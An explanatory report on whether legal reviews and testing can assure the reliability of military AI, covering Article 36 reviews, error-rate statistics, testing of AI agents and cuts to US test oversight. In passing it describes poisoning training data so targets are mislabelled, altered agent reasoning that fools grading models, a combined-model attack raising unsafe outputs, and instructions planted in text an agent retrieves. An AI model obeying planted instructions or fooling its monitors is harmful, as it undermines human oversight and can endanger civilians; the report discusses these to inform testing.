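# Legal review and the reliability of military AI: what checks before use can and cannot assure

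## The checks a military AI tool passes before use

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort surveillance video, plan supply, recommend targets and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. Before such a tool reaches a unit, engineers test it, lawyers assess whether forces could use it lawfully, and senior officials may have to approve it. Commanders often consult lawyers again before an attack. Does requiring a lawyer's approval before use make a tool reliable?

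A legal review cannot by itself establish that a military AI tool is reliable. The lawyer gives a legal opinion based on engineers' findings about the tool and assumptions about how soldiers will use it. *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, by Goussac and Liivoja, calls such reviews "essential but insufficient", partly because of the properties of AI software. It can be opaque, so nobody can trace why it produced a given output. It can be brittle, so its performance drops when conditions differ from those in its training data. An opponent can also tamper with it, for example by corrupting the training data so that the software mislabels targets in ways that ordinary tests do not reveal. A lawyer has to foresee a tool's effects to judge them, and each of these properties makes that harder.

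### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Its user switches it on but does not choose the specific object it hits. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it strikes when the readings match a stored description called a target profile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Under that definition, even a landmine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, so a weapon does not need AI to qualify. The definition excludes a weapon that only navigates by itself or that locks on to a target a person has already chosen. The boundary is still disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons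 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) as pushing AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means.

A decision-support system is software that helps people make military decisions by giving them information or recommendations. It might flag vehicles in drone footage or rank possible targets, but a person decides whether to fire.

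A person using a decision-support system can in principle check each recommendation before a strike, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens that safeguard. An autonomous weapon's design guarantees human judgement only up to the moment of activation. The ICRC concludes that, before activating the weapon, the commander must assess every strike it might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it stays active.

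### Two things called legal review

"Legal review before use" can mean a judgement about the tool or a judgement about an attack.

In a weapons review, a government lawyer examines the tool before fielding, ordinarily once, and assesses whether forces can use it lawfully and under what conditions. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct these reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but both review weapons as a matter of national policy. In answers to a research institute's questionnaire, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) traced the American practice to World War I, when the Army's legal office advised that new armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. Pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do if they captured them.

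Operational legal advice is the advice a military lawyer gives a commander on a particular attack or operation. Article 82 of the same treaty obliges states to make such lawyers available "when necessary", which states interpret differently. According to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, some appoint an adviser at nearly every level of command, while others keep them at higher headquarters or call on them only as the need arises. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) treats legal advice as essential from the strategic decision to commit forces down to the tactical level. Whatever the arrangement, the commander makes the decision and remains responsible for it. The same lawyers sometimes take part in weapons reviews too, which makes the two procedures harder to keep separate.

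A rifle will pass a weapons review, but a soldier can still commit a crime with it by shooting a prisoner. The U.S. Department of Defense said in its 2017 answers that most weapons are lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, and that it may take the facts of a particular operation to determine whether an attack would be directed only at military objectives. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) make a similar point about software in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. They argue that Lavender and Gospel, two decision-support systems that the Israel Defense Forces reportedly used for targeting in Gaza, could both in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They see the problem less in the systems' design than in their use, because the systems produced so much targeting data, so quickly, that complying with the law became harder in practice.

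### The checks in order

A military AI tool can go through six checks before it is used in an attack. The checks overlap, and many tools do not go through all of them. They are listed below roughly in the order they happen.

In test and evaluation, engineers and military testers try to establish what a system can do and where it fails. They need to run trials under conditions close to real use and analyse the results. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. No programme of trials can be complete. The ICRC's *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019), delivered to a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, pointed out that testers cannot try every input an autonomous system might receive from its surroundings.

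The weapons review comes next, and an authorised lawyer needs extensive documentation for it. As of 2017, the US Navy required a description of the weapon and all its parts, the plan for its use, its accuracy compared with that of similar weapons that had already been legally reviewed, its effects on bodies and objects, and any test data.

The senior review applies to certain autonomous weapons in the United States. Senior Department of Defense officials check whether the weapon satisfies the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, once before development and again before fielding. They need the test results and must know how the military intends to use the weapon.

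A company that builds or licenses an AI model can also state in its contract which uses it permits. It is well placed to set these limits because it often knows more than the armed forces about how the model was trained and tested. This check is under political pressure in the United States. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

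The armed service that fields the tool is responsible for training its operators. The service's instructors must check whether operators know what the tool can do, when to distrust it and what the law requires of them. To do this, instructors need the testers' findings and the lawyers' restrictions in a form that operators can apply. Compliance with the law depends on training more than one might expect, because American lawyers who review a weapon generally cannot impose conditions on its use by themselves. They can only advise others to provide training, doctrine or rules of engagement.

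The last check is operational legal advice. The commander's legal adviser considers whether a specific attack, using a given weapon at a given place and time, would comply with the law. The answer depends on current intelligence about the target and nearby civilians, and on how the tool behaves in those conditions.

Wood and Hamilton (2026) note in *Winning by the Rules* that the American weapons review, senior review, and test and evaluation all draw on the same evidence. Treating them as independent checks would therefore be a mistake. If the trials missed a failure, the lawyer and officials who read the trial reports will probably miss it too. The evidence may also lose detail as it is passed on. A tester watches the system fail, the reviewing lawyer reads a summary of the failures, and an adviser in a headquarters two years later may have seen neither the failures nor the summary.

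### The rules of war behind the checks

The legal checks apply international humanitarian law, the treaty and customary rules that govern conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules matter most for attacks.

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection if they are wounded or surrender. Objects can change status too. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian lorry that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is one only while the army uses it that way.

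The rule of proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker may expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time. The rule sets no fixed ratio of deaths to advantage that a programmer could write into software.

Precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include verifying the target, choosing the weapon and method that will harm civilians least, warning them when circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

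All three rules depend on circumstances, so a weapons review cannot determine in advance whether a particular use will comply with them. It can determine whether the law forbids the weapon as such. One ground for forbidding a weapon is that nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Lawyers call such a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and a tool's performance bears directly on whether it is one.

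### Reliable, predictable, lawful

Reliability is how often a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in a given situation, including when it will fail. A particular use is lawful if it complies with the rules just described. The ICRC's 2019 statement ties both reliability and predictability to the system's design, the task, the environment and how the system and environment interact. A reliability figure therefore means very little without the conditions it applies to.

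Three invented tools show how far these properties can separate.

Software that finds tanks in aerial photographs is reliable if it labels 98 out of 100 vehicles correctly in tests that match its operating conditions (the places, targets, data, users and opponents for which its makers designed and tested it). But the makers cannot predict which vehicles it will mislabel, or whether it will mistake a bus or a barn for a tank. At that rate, it would mislabel about 200 of 10,000 vehicles, and nobody would know which ones.

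An acoustic sensor detects approaching drones well in calm air but detects nothing once the wind passes 30 kilometres an hour. In a windy valley it misses half the drones that fly over. Its reliability there is poor, but a commander might reasonably prefer it to the tank finder because anyone with a wind gauge can tell when to ignore it.

A missile homes in on one model of enemy radar and hits it 99 times in 100, as the manual describes. A commander fires it at a radar in the courtyard of a crowded apartment block, expecting to kill dozens of residents for a minor military advantage that will last an hour. The missile works as described, but the attack is unlawful because the expected civilian deaths are excessive in relation to that advantage.

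In the ICRC's view, a weapon that is unpredictable by design is unlawful by its nature, because whoever launches it cannot be reasonably certain of its effects. By that reasoning, the tank finder could be acceptable as a decision-support system, with an analyst checking every label, but unacceptable as the trigger of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC conceded in 2019 that it was hard to say exactly how much predictability the law requires, and asked states for their views. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2020) also asked what level of predictability is appropriate in any given use.

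### Accidental misuse

A tool can also do harm through accidental misuse, which is use outside the tested or approved conditions without intent to break the rules. Suppose the makers of the tank finder trained and tested it on photographs of desert in summer, and a unit that has moved to a snow-covered forest trusts it as before. Nobody has knowingly broken a rule, and the software works as its makers built it, but the figure of 98 in 100 doesn't apply there. If the software overlooked a tank in the summer desert, that would be a malfunction. If an officer knew that the vehicles it had flagged were tractors, ordered a strike anyway and blamed the software, that would be deliberate abuse.

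Testing can measure malfunctions, and military discipline and criminal law exist to deal with abuse. It is less clear which check covers accidental misuse. A weapons review assumes normal or expected use. The ICRC's guide to these reviews accepts that a state need not foresee every possible misuse, because almost any weapon can be used unlawfully and none would pass otherwise. But the ICRC also holds that a reviewer cannot assess a weapon apart from its expected method of use, and what a state should expect is open to argument. Once officials know that units routinely use a tool in conditions it was not tested for, they can hardly call this use unforeseeable.

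Project Maven, a US system first used to analyse video, drifted from that purpose as its operators experimented with it and eventually used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that such a shift can take a tool beyond what its original approval covered, so that it needs a new review.

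## What testing can show about reliability

Engineers often summarize test results as one reliability figure, such as the tank finder's 98 correct labels in 100. Whether that figure describes the tool's performance in an operation depends on how testers chose the trials and how closely the operation resembles them.

### How testers produce a reliability figure

Testers begin by defining the task and the operating conditions. "Find tanks" is too vague to test; a testable version is "Label every vehicle in daylight photographs of dry, open ground taken from a height of 3,000 metres." This definition also makes clear that the results will not cover night flights or forests.

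Testers then sample trials from those conditions. The US Department of Defense divides this work into two stages, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Contractors and government testers do developmental testing to get feedback on a design before production. Government testers alone do operational testing, to judge whether the system is effective in realistic conditions before full-rate production. An operational trial is usually the better guide to performance in the field, but it comes late, when changing the design is expensive.

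To score the trials, testers need someone who knows the right answer to each one, and they must decide which errors count. Suppose the tank finder classifies 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks, and mislabels 2% of the tanks and 2% of everything else. It correctly flags 98 tanks, misses 2, and wrongly flags 198 lorries, buses and tractors. About two-thirds of the vehicles it flags are not tanks, although it labels 98% of all vehicles correctly. Testers therefore need to report misses and false alarms separately.

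The last step is to state how far the result could be a matter of luck. Suppose a tool has a probability p of making an error in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that it gets through n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no errors want to know how high p could be before such a clean run becomes implausible. By convention they draw the line at 5% and solve

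(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a tool completes 300 trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1%. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error.

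One error in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%, and testers would need 473 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring it back down to 1%. The tank finder made 2 errors in 100 trials, so the best estimate of its error rate is 2%, but at the same level of confidence the true rate could be as high as 6%.

Testers can also violate the assumption of independence without noticing. Three hundred photographs might show the same 30 vehicles ten times each. If the software treats a given vehicle the same way every time, the testers have run only 30 independent trials, and a test with no errors supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 10%.

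### When conditions change

Even a well-run test measures performance in one mix of conditions. A tool's error rate in use is the average of its error rates in all the conditions a unit meets, weighted by each condition's share of the work.

Take an invented tool that makes errors 2% of the time in open terrain and 15% of the time in cities. Its testers run 90% of their trials in open terrain and 10% in cities:

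0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%

A unit then takes the tool to a war in which 40% of the work is in open terrain and 60% is in cities:

0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 15% = 9.8%

The error rate has roughly tripled, though nobody has changed the software. Running more trials with the old mix would not have helped. With 30,000 trials, the testers would have known the 3.3% rate very precisely, but it would have been just as wrong for the war the unit was sent to fight.

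Reporting the error rate for each condition separately is a partial remedy, because a planner can then recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of conditions. But the rare conditions need enough trials. A test of 100 trials in the original mix includes only ten in cities, and a tool with a 15% error rate there would make no errors in those ten about one time in five. The planner also can't calculate the overall rate if the new mix includes a condition that nobody tested. If a tenth of the work is in snow, for example, errors there could add anything from zero to ten percentage points to the overall rate.

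### Why testers miss failures

To use this sum, testers must know which conditions matter, and with most machines they have a fair idea. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) observes that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas AI failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. This is partly because AI software is opaque, brittle, exposed to hostile manipulation and dependent on input data.

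Experiments on language models illustrate all four. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. The experiments were not trials of military systems, but armed forces are now buying software built on such models for their headquarters.

When testers find an error in an opaque tool, they cannot tell which other inputs will produce the same mistake. They can try to get around this by having the model write out its reasoning and a second model grade the record. Khalifa and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of software agents while leaving their actions unchanged, and found that this raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. A persuasive explanation is therefore weak evidence that the tool did the right thing.

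A system that performs well on average may still handle change badly. Rana and colleagues (2025) tested conversational agents by changing the goal partway through the task. Agents with a high overall success rate could still recover poorly or adapt slowly.

The bound of 3/n assumes that a tool will meet much the same mix of inputs in use as it did in the test. Hostile manipulation breaks this assumption, because an opponent looks for inputs that make the tool fail and then supplies them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) attacked two language models that seemed safe. Each model produced unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the two produced them 43% of the time when the attacker used them in combination. Testing the models only one at a time would have badly underestimated the danger.

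Some software stores data it takes in during use, so input data can continue to affect its behaviour after training. Dabas and colleagues (2026) changed the contents of an agent's memory while keeping its surroundings and tools the same, and compared the results with those of an agent that had no memory, so they could trace differences in behaviour to the memory alone. Two copies of the same software version can therefore behave differently because of what each has stored since its last test.

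### Agents that take many steps

A classifier such as the tank finder takes one input and gives one output, which a tester can compare with the right answer. An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of steps, which may include searching databases, using other software, storing notes and giving parts of the job to other agents. In June 2026 the US Department of Defense launched Agent Network, a system of agents meant to scan intelligence and operational data continuously and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

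Such testing is hard because errors accumulate over many steps and an agent can take many different paths. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, an agent would complete a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time. If it chose among five actions at each of ten steps, it could follow almost ten million different paths. In practice, errors are not independent, because each step uses the output of the last and an early error can affect everything that follows. Testers therefore cannot calculate the reliability of the whole task by multiplying the reliability of its steps.

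Testers also can't judge an agent by its final answer alone, because it may reach an acceptable result after calling the wrong tool or taking an irreversible action. They have to examine the steps it took, but many tasks have several acceptable sequences of steps and no agreed list of them.

Richard and colleagues examined how far established methods can address this. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices depend on, and argue that all eight hold less well for agents.

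One assumption behind testing is that testers can sort situations into classes and try a sample from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that recommends how to move units around a theatre of war. In one case it moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and in another, an hour before the attack, it moves the unit screening the main force and leaves that force exposed. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one.

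Testers also normally decide what information a system will receive. An agent that tracks ships at sea, however, chooses which radars and reporting networks to query. If it queries different sources in fog than in clear weather, testers can't easily tell whether a change in performance comes from the fog or from the choice of sources. An opponent can also plant instructions in text that an agent retrieves, and the model may follow them.

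The confidence bound may not hold for an agent with memory, because its derivation requires n independent trials of the same system, and an agent that remembers earlier trials is slightly different each time. Testers could restore something close to independence by wiping the memory before every trial, but they would then be measuring a blank agent, while the one aboard ship has accumulated weeks of observations and inferences. The test result can therefore become a poor guide to the agent's reliability even if no one changes the software.

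An agent's goals can shift too. A planning agent may change its priorities because new intelligence justifies it or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output can look the same in both cases. Groups of agents can also fail in ways that no test of a single agent would reveal. One agent might draw up a workable supply plan and another a sound strike plan, but if the plans use different timetables, the fault appears only when someone combines them.

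Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. They propose ten narrower claims, for which testers could gather evidence separately. Three concern whether testers can specify the system's behaviour:

- The agent has a delimited role and context in which commanders may trust it.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
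- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the agent carries them out.

Three more concern stability. Testers should be able to tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs, trace the change to its cause, and make corrections take effect quickly enough for the mission. The remaining four concern groups of agents: whether evidence about each member holds for the group, and whether testers can observe what the agents pass to one another, trace errors to their origin, and detect capabilities or goals that emerge only in the group.

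Some methods for supporting these claims already exist. Developers of automated cars declare the roads, speeds and weather for which they designed a vehicle, then sample test scenarios from that range. Military testers could do the same for an agent, although a battlefield is much harder to describe in advance and includes an enemy who tries to create conditions the description doesn't cover. Testers can measure ordinary variation by running the same task many times from the same starting memory. They can also keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested and feed it a sample of live inputs to see how far the fielded agent has diverged.

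Measuring how much results vary between runs is worthwhile. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), cited by Richard and colleagues, found that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation. Where no method can supply the evidence, Richard and colleagues propose that officials set conditions under which a test result expires and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

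The proposal has not been tested. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from public documents and the known properties of agents, and acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of them. Their objection about memory is the hardest to dismiss because it follows from the mathematics of the confidence bound.

### Readiness levels for AI

Officials also need a way to decide when a tool has had enough testing. The US Department of Defense has long rated new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels. Level 1 means researchers have observed the basic principles, and level 9 means the finished system has worked successfully in its operational environment. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. An AI model could reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a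 prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

They propose keeping the staged levels and adding five criteria, each of which works as a gate that the tool must pass before full deployment:

- *Alignment*: the tool's behaviour matches the commander's goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement.
- *Justified confidence*: test evidence shows that the tool performs reliably within acceptable risk, including under stress.
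- *Governance*: people are accountable for the tool, keep track of its versions and monitor it after fielding.
- *Data readiness*: the training and test data are large, varied and accurate enough for the mission.
- *Human readiness*: operators have the training and procedures to use the tool, and neither over-trust nor ignore it.

The main advantage of gates over an average score is that an impressive demonstration cannot make up for poor data. The data gate would also prompt someone to ask how many of the test photographs showed cities.

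Setting the standard for each gate is difficult. Browne and Bailey suggest that a tool might pass on alignment if extensive testing found no violations of certain constraints. By the earlier derivation, 300 such tests without a violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of nearly 1%. They accept that an AI tool may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, which takes time and money, and that complete confidence is impossible. Someone still has to decide whether, for example, a 5% error rate is tolerable for the mission.

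### The 2025 audit of US testing policy

Rules that officials write years before a test begins partly determine whether testers get thousands of trials or access to a tool's training data. GAO audited those rules between August 2023 and December 2025. The audit covered weapons in general, and GAO's main concern was that the department delivers them too slowly. The findings matter for AI because they are about when testers join a programme and what information they can get.

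GAO compared the department's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly as a design develops and collect feedback from users throughout. These companies also use digital twins, computer models that mirror a particular product. The department's policies for software and for urgent needs reflected some of these practices. Its policies for major weapons programmes and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, largely did not. Those two routes account for most weapons spending.

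In nearly half of the eight programmes that GAO examined, officials had not asked testers for advice when they drew up the acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes what a contractor must hand over. Air Force testers said it had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation to get data and models from a contractor. For an AI tool, such a delay could leave testers without the information they need to choose their trials well. Army testers told GAO that they can use digital models to run far more simulations than live tests, including in weather that the test range may not have on the day. But a simulation can miss failures caused by conditions it leaves out, such as fog.

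Most of GAO's 13 recommendations were to consult testers on the acquisition strategy, test iteratively with digital models, or make formal agreements to gather users' feedback. The department replied in November 2025.

| Subject of the recommendations | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Department-wide testing policy | 3 | Partly agreed with all three |
| Department-wide acquisition policy | 1 | Agreed |
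| Air Force testing policy | 3 | Agreed with all three |
| Army testing policy | 3 | Agreed with all three |
| Navy testing policy | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one |

The Air Force agreed with the three recommendations made to it but said existing policy already met two of them, which GAO disputed. The Navy rejected formal user agreements because, it said, its programmes already consult fleet operators. The department and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not intended to do so and clarified the text.

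In March 2026 GAO listed all 13 recommendations as open. The department and the services gave target dates between the end of 2026 and January 2028 for every recommendation except the one the Navy had rejected. A letter to the Defense Secretary published by Senator Warren's office (2026) on 12 August said the department had still not addressed any of them.

### The independent test office

The armed services run most tests of their own weapons and have an interest in good results. Congress therefore created the independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee operational and live-fire testing, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests. DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports to the Defense Secretary and Congress.

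On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. It had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left it with 30. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number rose to 45 by September 2025. It was still 45 in January 2026, a little over a third of the 126 originally authorised.

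The recovery was uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a separate audit of the reorganisation, reports that the group overseeing land warfare went from 19 positions to 4 and then back to only 5. The cyber group fell from 10 to 5 and returned to 9. The office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. In its 2023 plan, the office had said that testers needed updated guidance on AI-enabled systems.

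Hegseth argued that DOT&E did redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying in similar terms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, because troops who wait years for a useful tool also run a risk, and extra reviewers do not automatically improve tests. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing.

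The staff who assess individual programmes gave GAO a less reassuring account. They said they now had more programmes to cover, some in areas of warfare they did not know well, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Hegseth's order had also ended all contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). One contractor had managed the office's test data, and GAO found that ending this support disrupted access to the data for about two months.

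The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the department had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, and staff told GAO that the services could use that faster acquisition route to avoid certain tests. GAO identified a risk in this reduced oversight but did not report a case in which a weapon had reached troops with a fault that the office would otherwise have caught.

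Outsiders now have less chance of finding such a case. The office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) attributes the letter to Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats. They asked the department to restore the reports and explain what analysis had led it to remove them.

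## How a weapons review reaches its decision

A reviewing lawyer has to use the testers' findings to answer the legal question in Article 36. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. Because of the words "some or all", a reviewer can accept a weapon, reject it, or find, for example, that the law allows it in a desert but forbids it in a town.

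The treaty's drafters left this judgement to each government. Some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to an earlier Lieber Institute article by Goussac and Liivoja, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The law also does not prescribe a method, as Sanders and Copeland point out in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). The usual starting point is the ICRC's non-binding *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), on which government experts from ten countries commented.

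### The evidence and the reviewers

Lawand recommends that reviewers receive a full technical description of the weapon, its intended targets and its means of causing damage. They also need its accuracy and failure rates, the area it covers, and evidence on whether its users can limit its effects in space and time. Reviewers should also have medical and environmental evidence, though it matters more for a new explosive than for new software.

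For an AI tool, the file should include a failure rate for each tested condition and a list of untested conditions. Lawand also recommends that reviewers have the power to order further tests. For example, a lawyer with that power could require trials in a city if none had taken place.

States organise weapons reviews differently. When Lawand surveyed published procedures in 2006, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees. Norway's included operational planners and defence researchers, and Sweden's included weapons researchers and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry. Australia and the United States each gave the job to a senior military lawyer, who consulted experts. In Britain, serving military lawyers at a defence research centre in Shrivenham conduct the reviews, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016).

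Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that reviewers need not be engineers but must understand how developers trained a system and what the test results mean. The law would allow a battlefield commander to conduct a review with a legal adviser's help. Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, because neither is likely to have the technical knowledge or access to people who have it.

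Lawand advises starting the review at the design stage and repeating it as the weapon develops, so that a state does not spend years on something it cannot lawfully use. A state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review rather than rely on the legal opinion of the seller or another government. An instruction from the Australian Department of Defence requires staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point, and requires a review before a weapon enters service. Early reviews save money, but they happen before most test results exist, so a lawyer can judge the idea of a weapon but knows little about how well it works.

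### The rules that reviewers apply

Reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. Such rules exist for poison, chemical weapons and blinding lasers, but none bans AI, so an AI-enabled weapon usually passes this step unless it carries a banned munition.

Reviewers then apply the general rules, which prohibit weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering or are indiscriminate, and weapons that their users intend or expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage. For AI, the rule on indiscriminate weapons matters most. The ICRC divides the relevant performance into several parts. The target profile must describe something that is legally a military objective, the sensor must detect the features in the profile, the software must trigger the strike correctly, and the munition must hit what the software chose.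 A weapon can perform well on three of these and still be unable to distinguish a troop carrier from a school bus.

Proportionality and precautions depend on the particular attack, but Lawand argues that a reviewer should still consider them where a problem is foreseeable. For example, a reviewer can say in advance that a weapon with a very wide blast radius will be hard to use lawfully against a target in a crowded district.

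Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers must also apply the Martens clause, a treaty provision from 1899. It keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Lawand holds that a weapon that existing rules do not cover could fail a review under the clause alone. Buchan treats the clause only as an aid to interpreting other rules, and the United States told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. If Lawand is right, a reviewer could reject an autonomous weapon that never missed its intended target, on the ground that machines should not select people to kill.

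Article 36 also covers law beyond the rules of war. Buchan notes that if an army expects to use an AI system for mass surveillance of a city, the reviewer may have to consider the residents' right to privacy.

### From a test result to a condition of use

A review can end in three ways. If the law forbids every normal use of the weapon, the state must stop developing or buying it. If the law permits every normal use, the project may proceed, although officials can still reject it on grounds of cost, ethics or strategy. The reviewer can also approve the weapon with conditions. Australia's published guide, which Buchan quotes, gives standard wording for this third outcome, stating that use is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations".

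Conditional approval suits AI tools because their performance varies greatly with their surroundings. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn that finding into a checklist for commanders.

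A hypothetical drone illustrates the reviewer's difficulty. It searches an area for self-propelled guns (armoured vehicles with long barrels) and attacks any it recognises. To find out how often it would attack the wrong thing, testers show it tractors, lorries and combine harvesters.

| Conditions | Civilian vehicles shown | Mistaken for guns |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground, dry weather | 600 | 0 |
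| Open ground, rain | 200 | 14 (7%) |
| Villages, dry weather | 150 | 12 (8%) |
| Snow | 0 | Unknown |

The lawyer can't call this drone indiscriminate by nature, because its users can direct it at guns in dry, open country. But the results do not support approval without limits, and nobody tested the drone in snow. A first draft of the condition might therefore read: "Units may activate the drone only over open ground, at least two kilometres from any village, and never in rain or snow."

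The lawyer must then consider the remaining risk of error, because a system that made no mistakes in 600 trials could still have an error rate of about 0.5%. If 40 civilian vehicles cross the search area during each flight, that rate would lead to about one wrongful attack every five flights. In rain, the same traffic would lead to nearly three per flight. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so the lawyer must decide whether the dry-weather risk is tolerable. The lawyer could add a second condition that units may use the drone only where the army has closed the roads to civilians, and for no more than 30 minutes at a time.

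Finally, someone has to put the conditions into a form that a drone crew can follow. Lawand recommends writing them into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. "Never in rain" might become an instruction to check a rain gauge within ten minutes of launch. The reviewer can also require a change to the weapon before approving it, such as a lock that prevents the drone from attacking when its sensor detects rain. The lock works even if the crew is tired or has never read the review, but it can enforce only conditions that the drone can measure, which do not include whether the army has closed the roads.

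### Normal or expected use

A written condition protects civilians only if crews follow it, but a reviewer does not have to assume that they will always misuse the weapon. Lawand quotes the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which limits the review to a weapon's "normal or expected use" and does not require a state to "foresee or analyse all possible misuses".

That clearly excuses a reviewer from considering an officer who deliberately sends the drone to attack a farmers' market. It is less clear whether the reviewer can also ignore a crew that checks the morning forecast, launches in sunshine and is still searching when it starts to rain.

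There are good reasons for the reviewer to consider the crew's mistake. The commentary excuses states from analysing "all possible" misuses, but that does not entitle them to ignore probable ones. Its example of misuse elsewhere, using a precise weapon abusively against civilians, is deliberate, unlike the crew's mistake. Lawand adds that a weapon's legality depends partly on "the manner in which it is expected to be used on the battlefield". If everyone involved expects crews to be caught in the rain now and then, that is part of the drone's expected use. The ICRC also requires commanders to account for reasonably foreseeable changes between activating an autonomous weapon and its strike. Rain can be such a change, so it would be odd if the reviewer did not have to consider it too.

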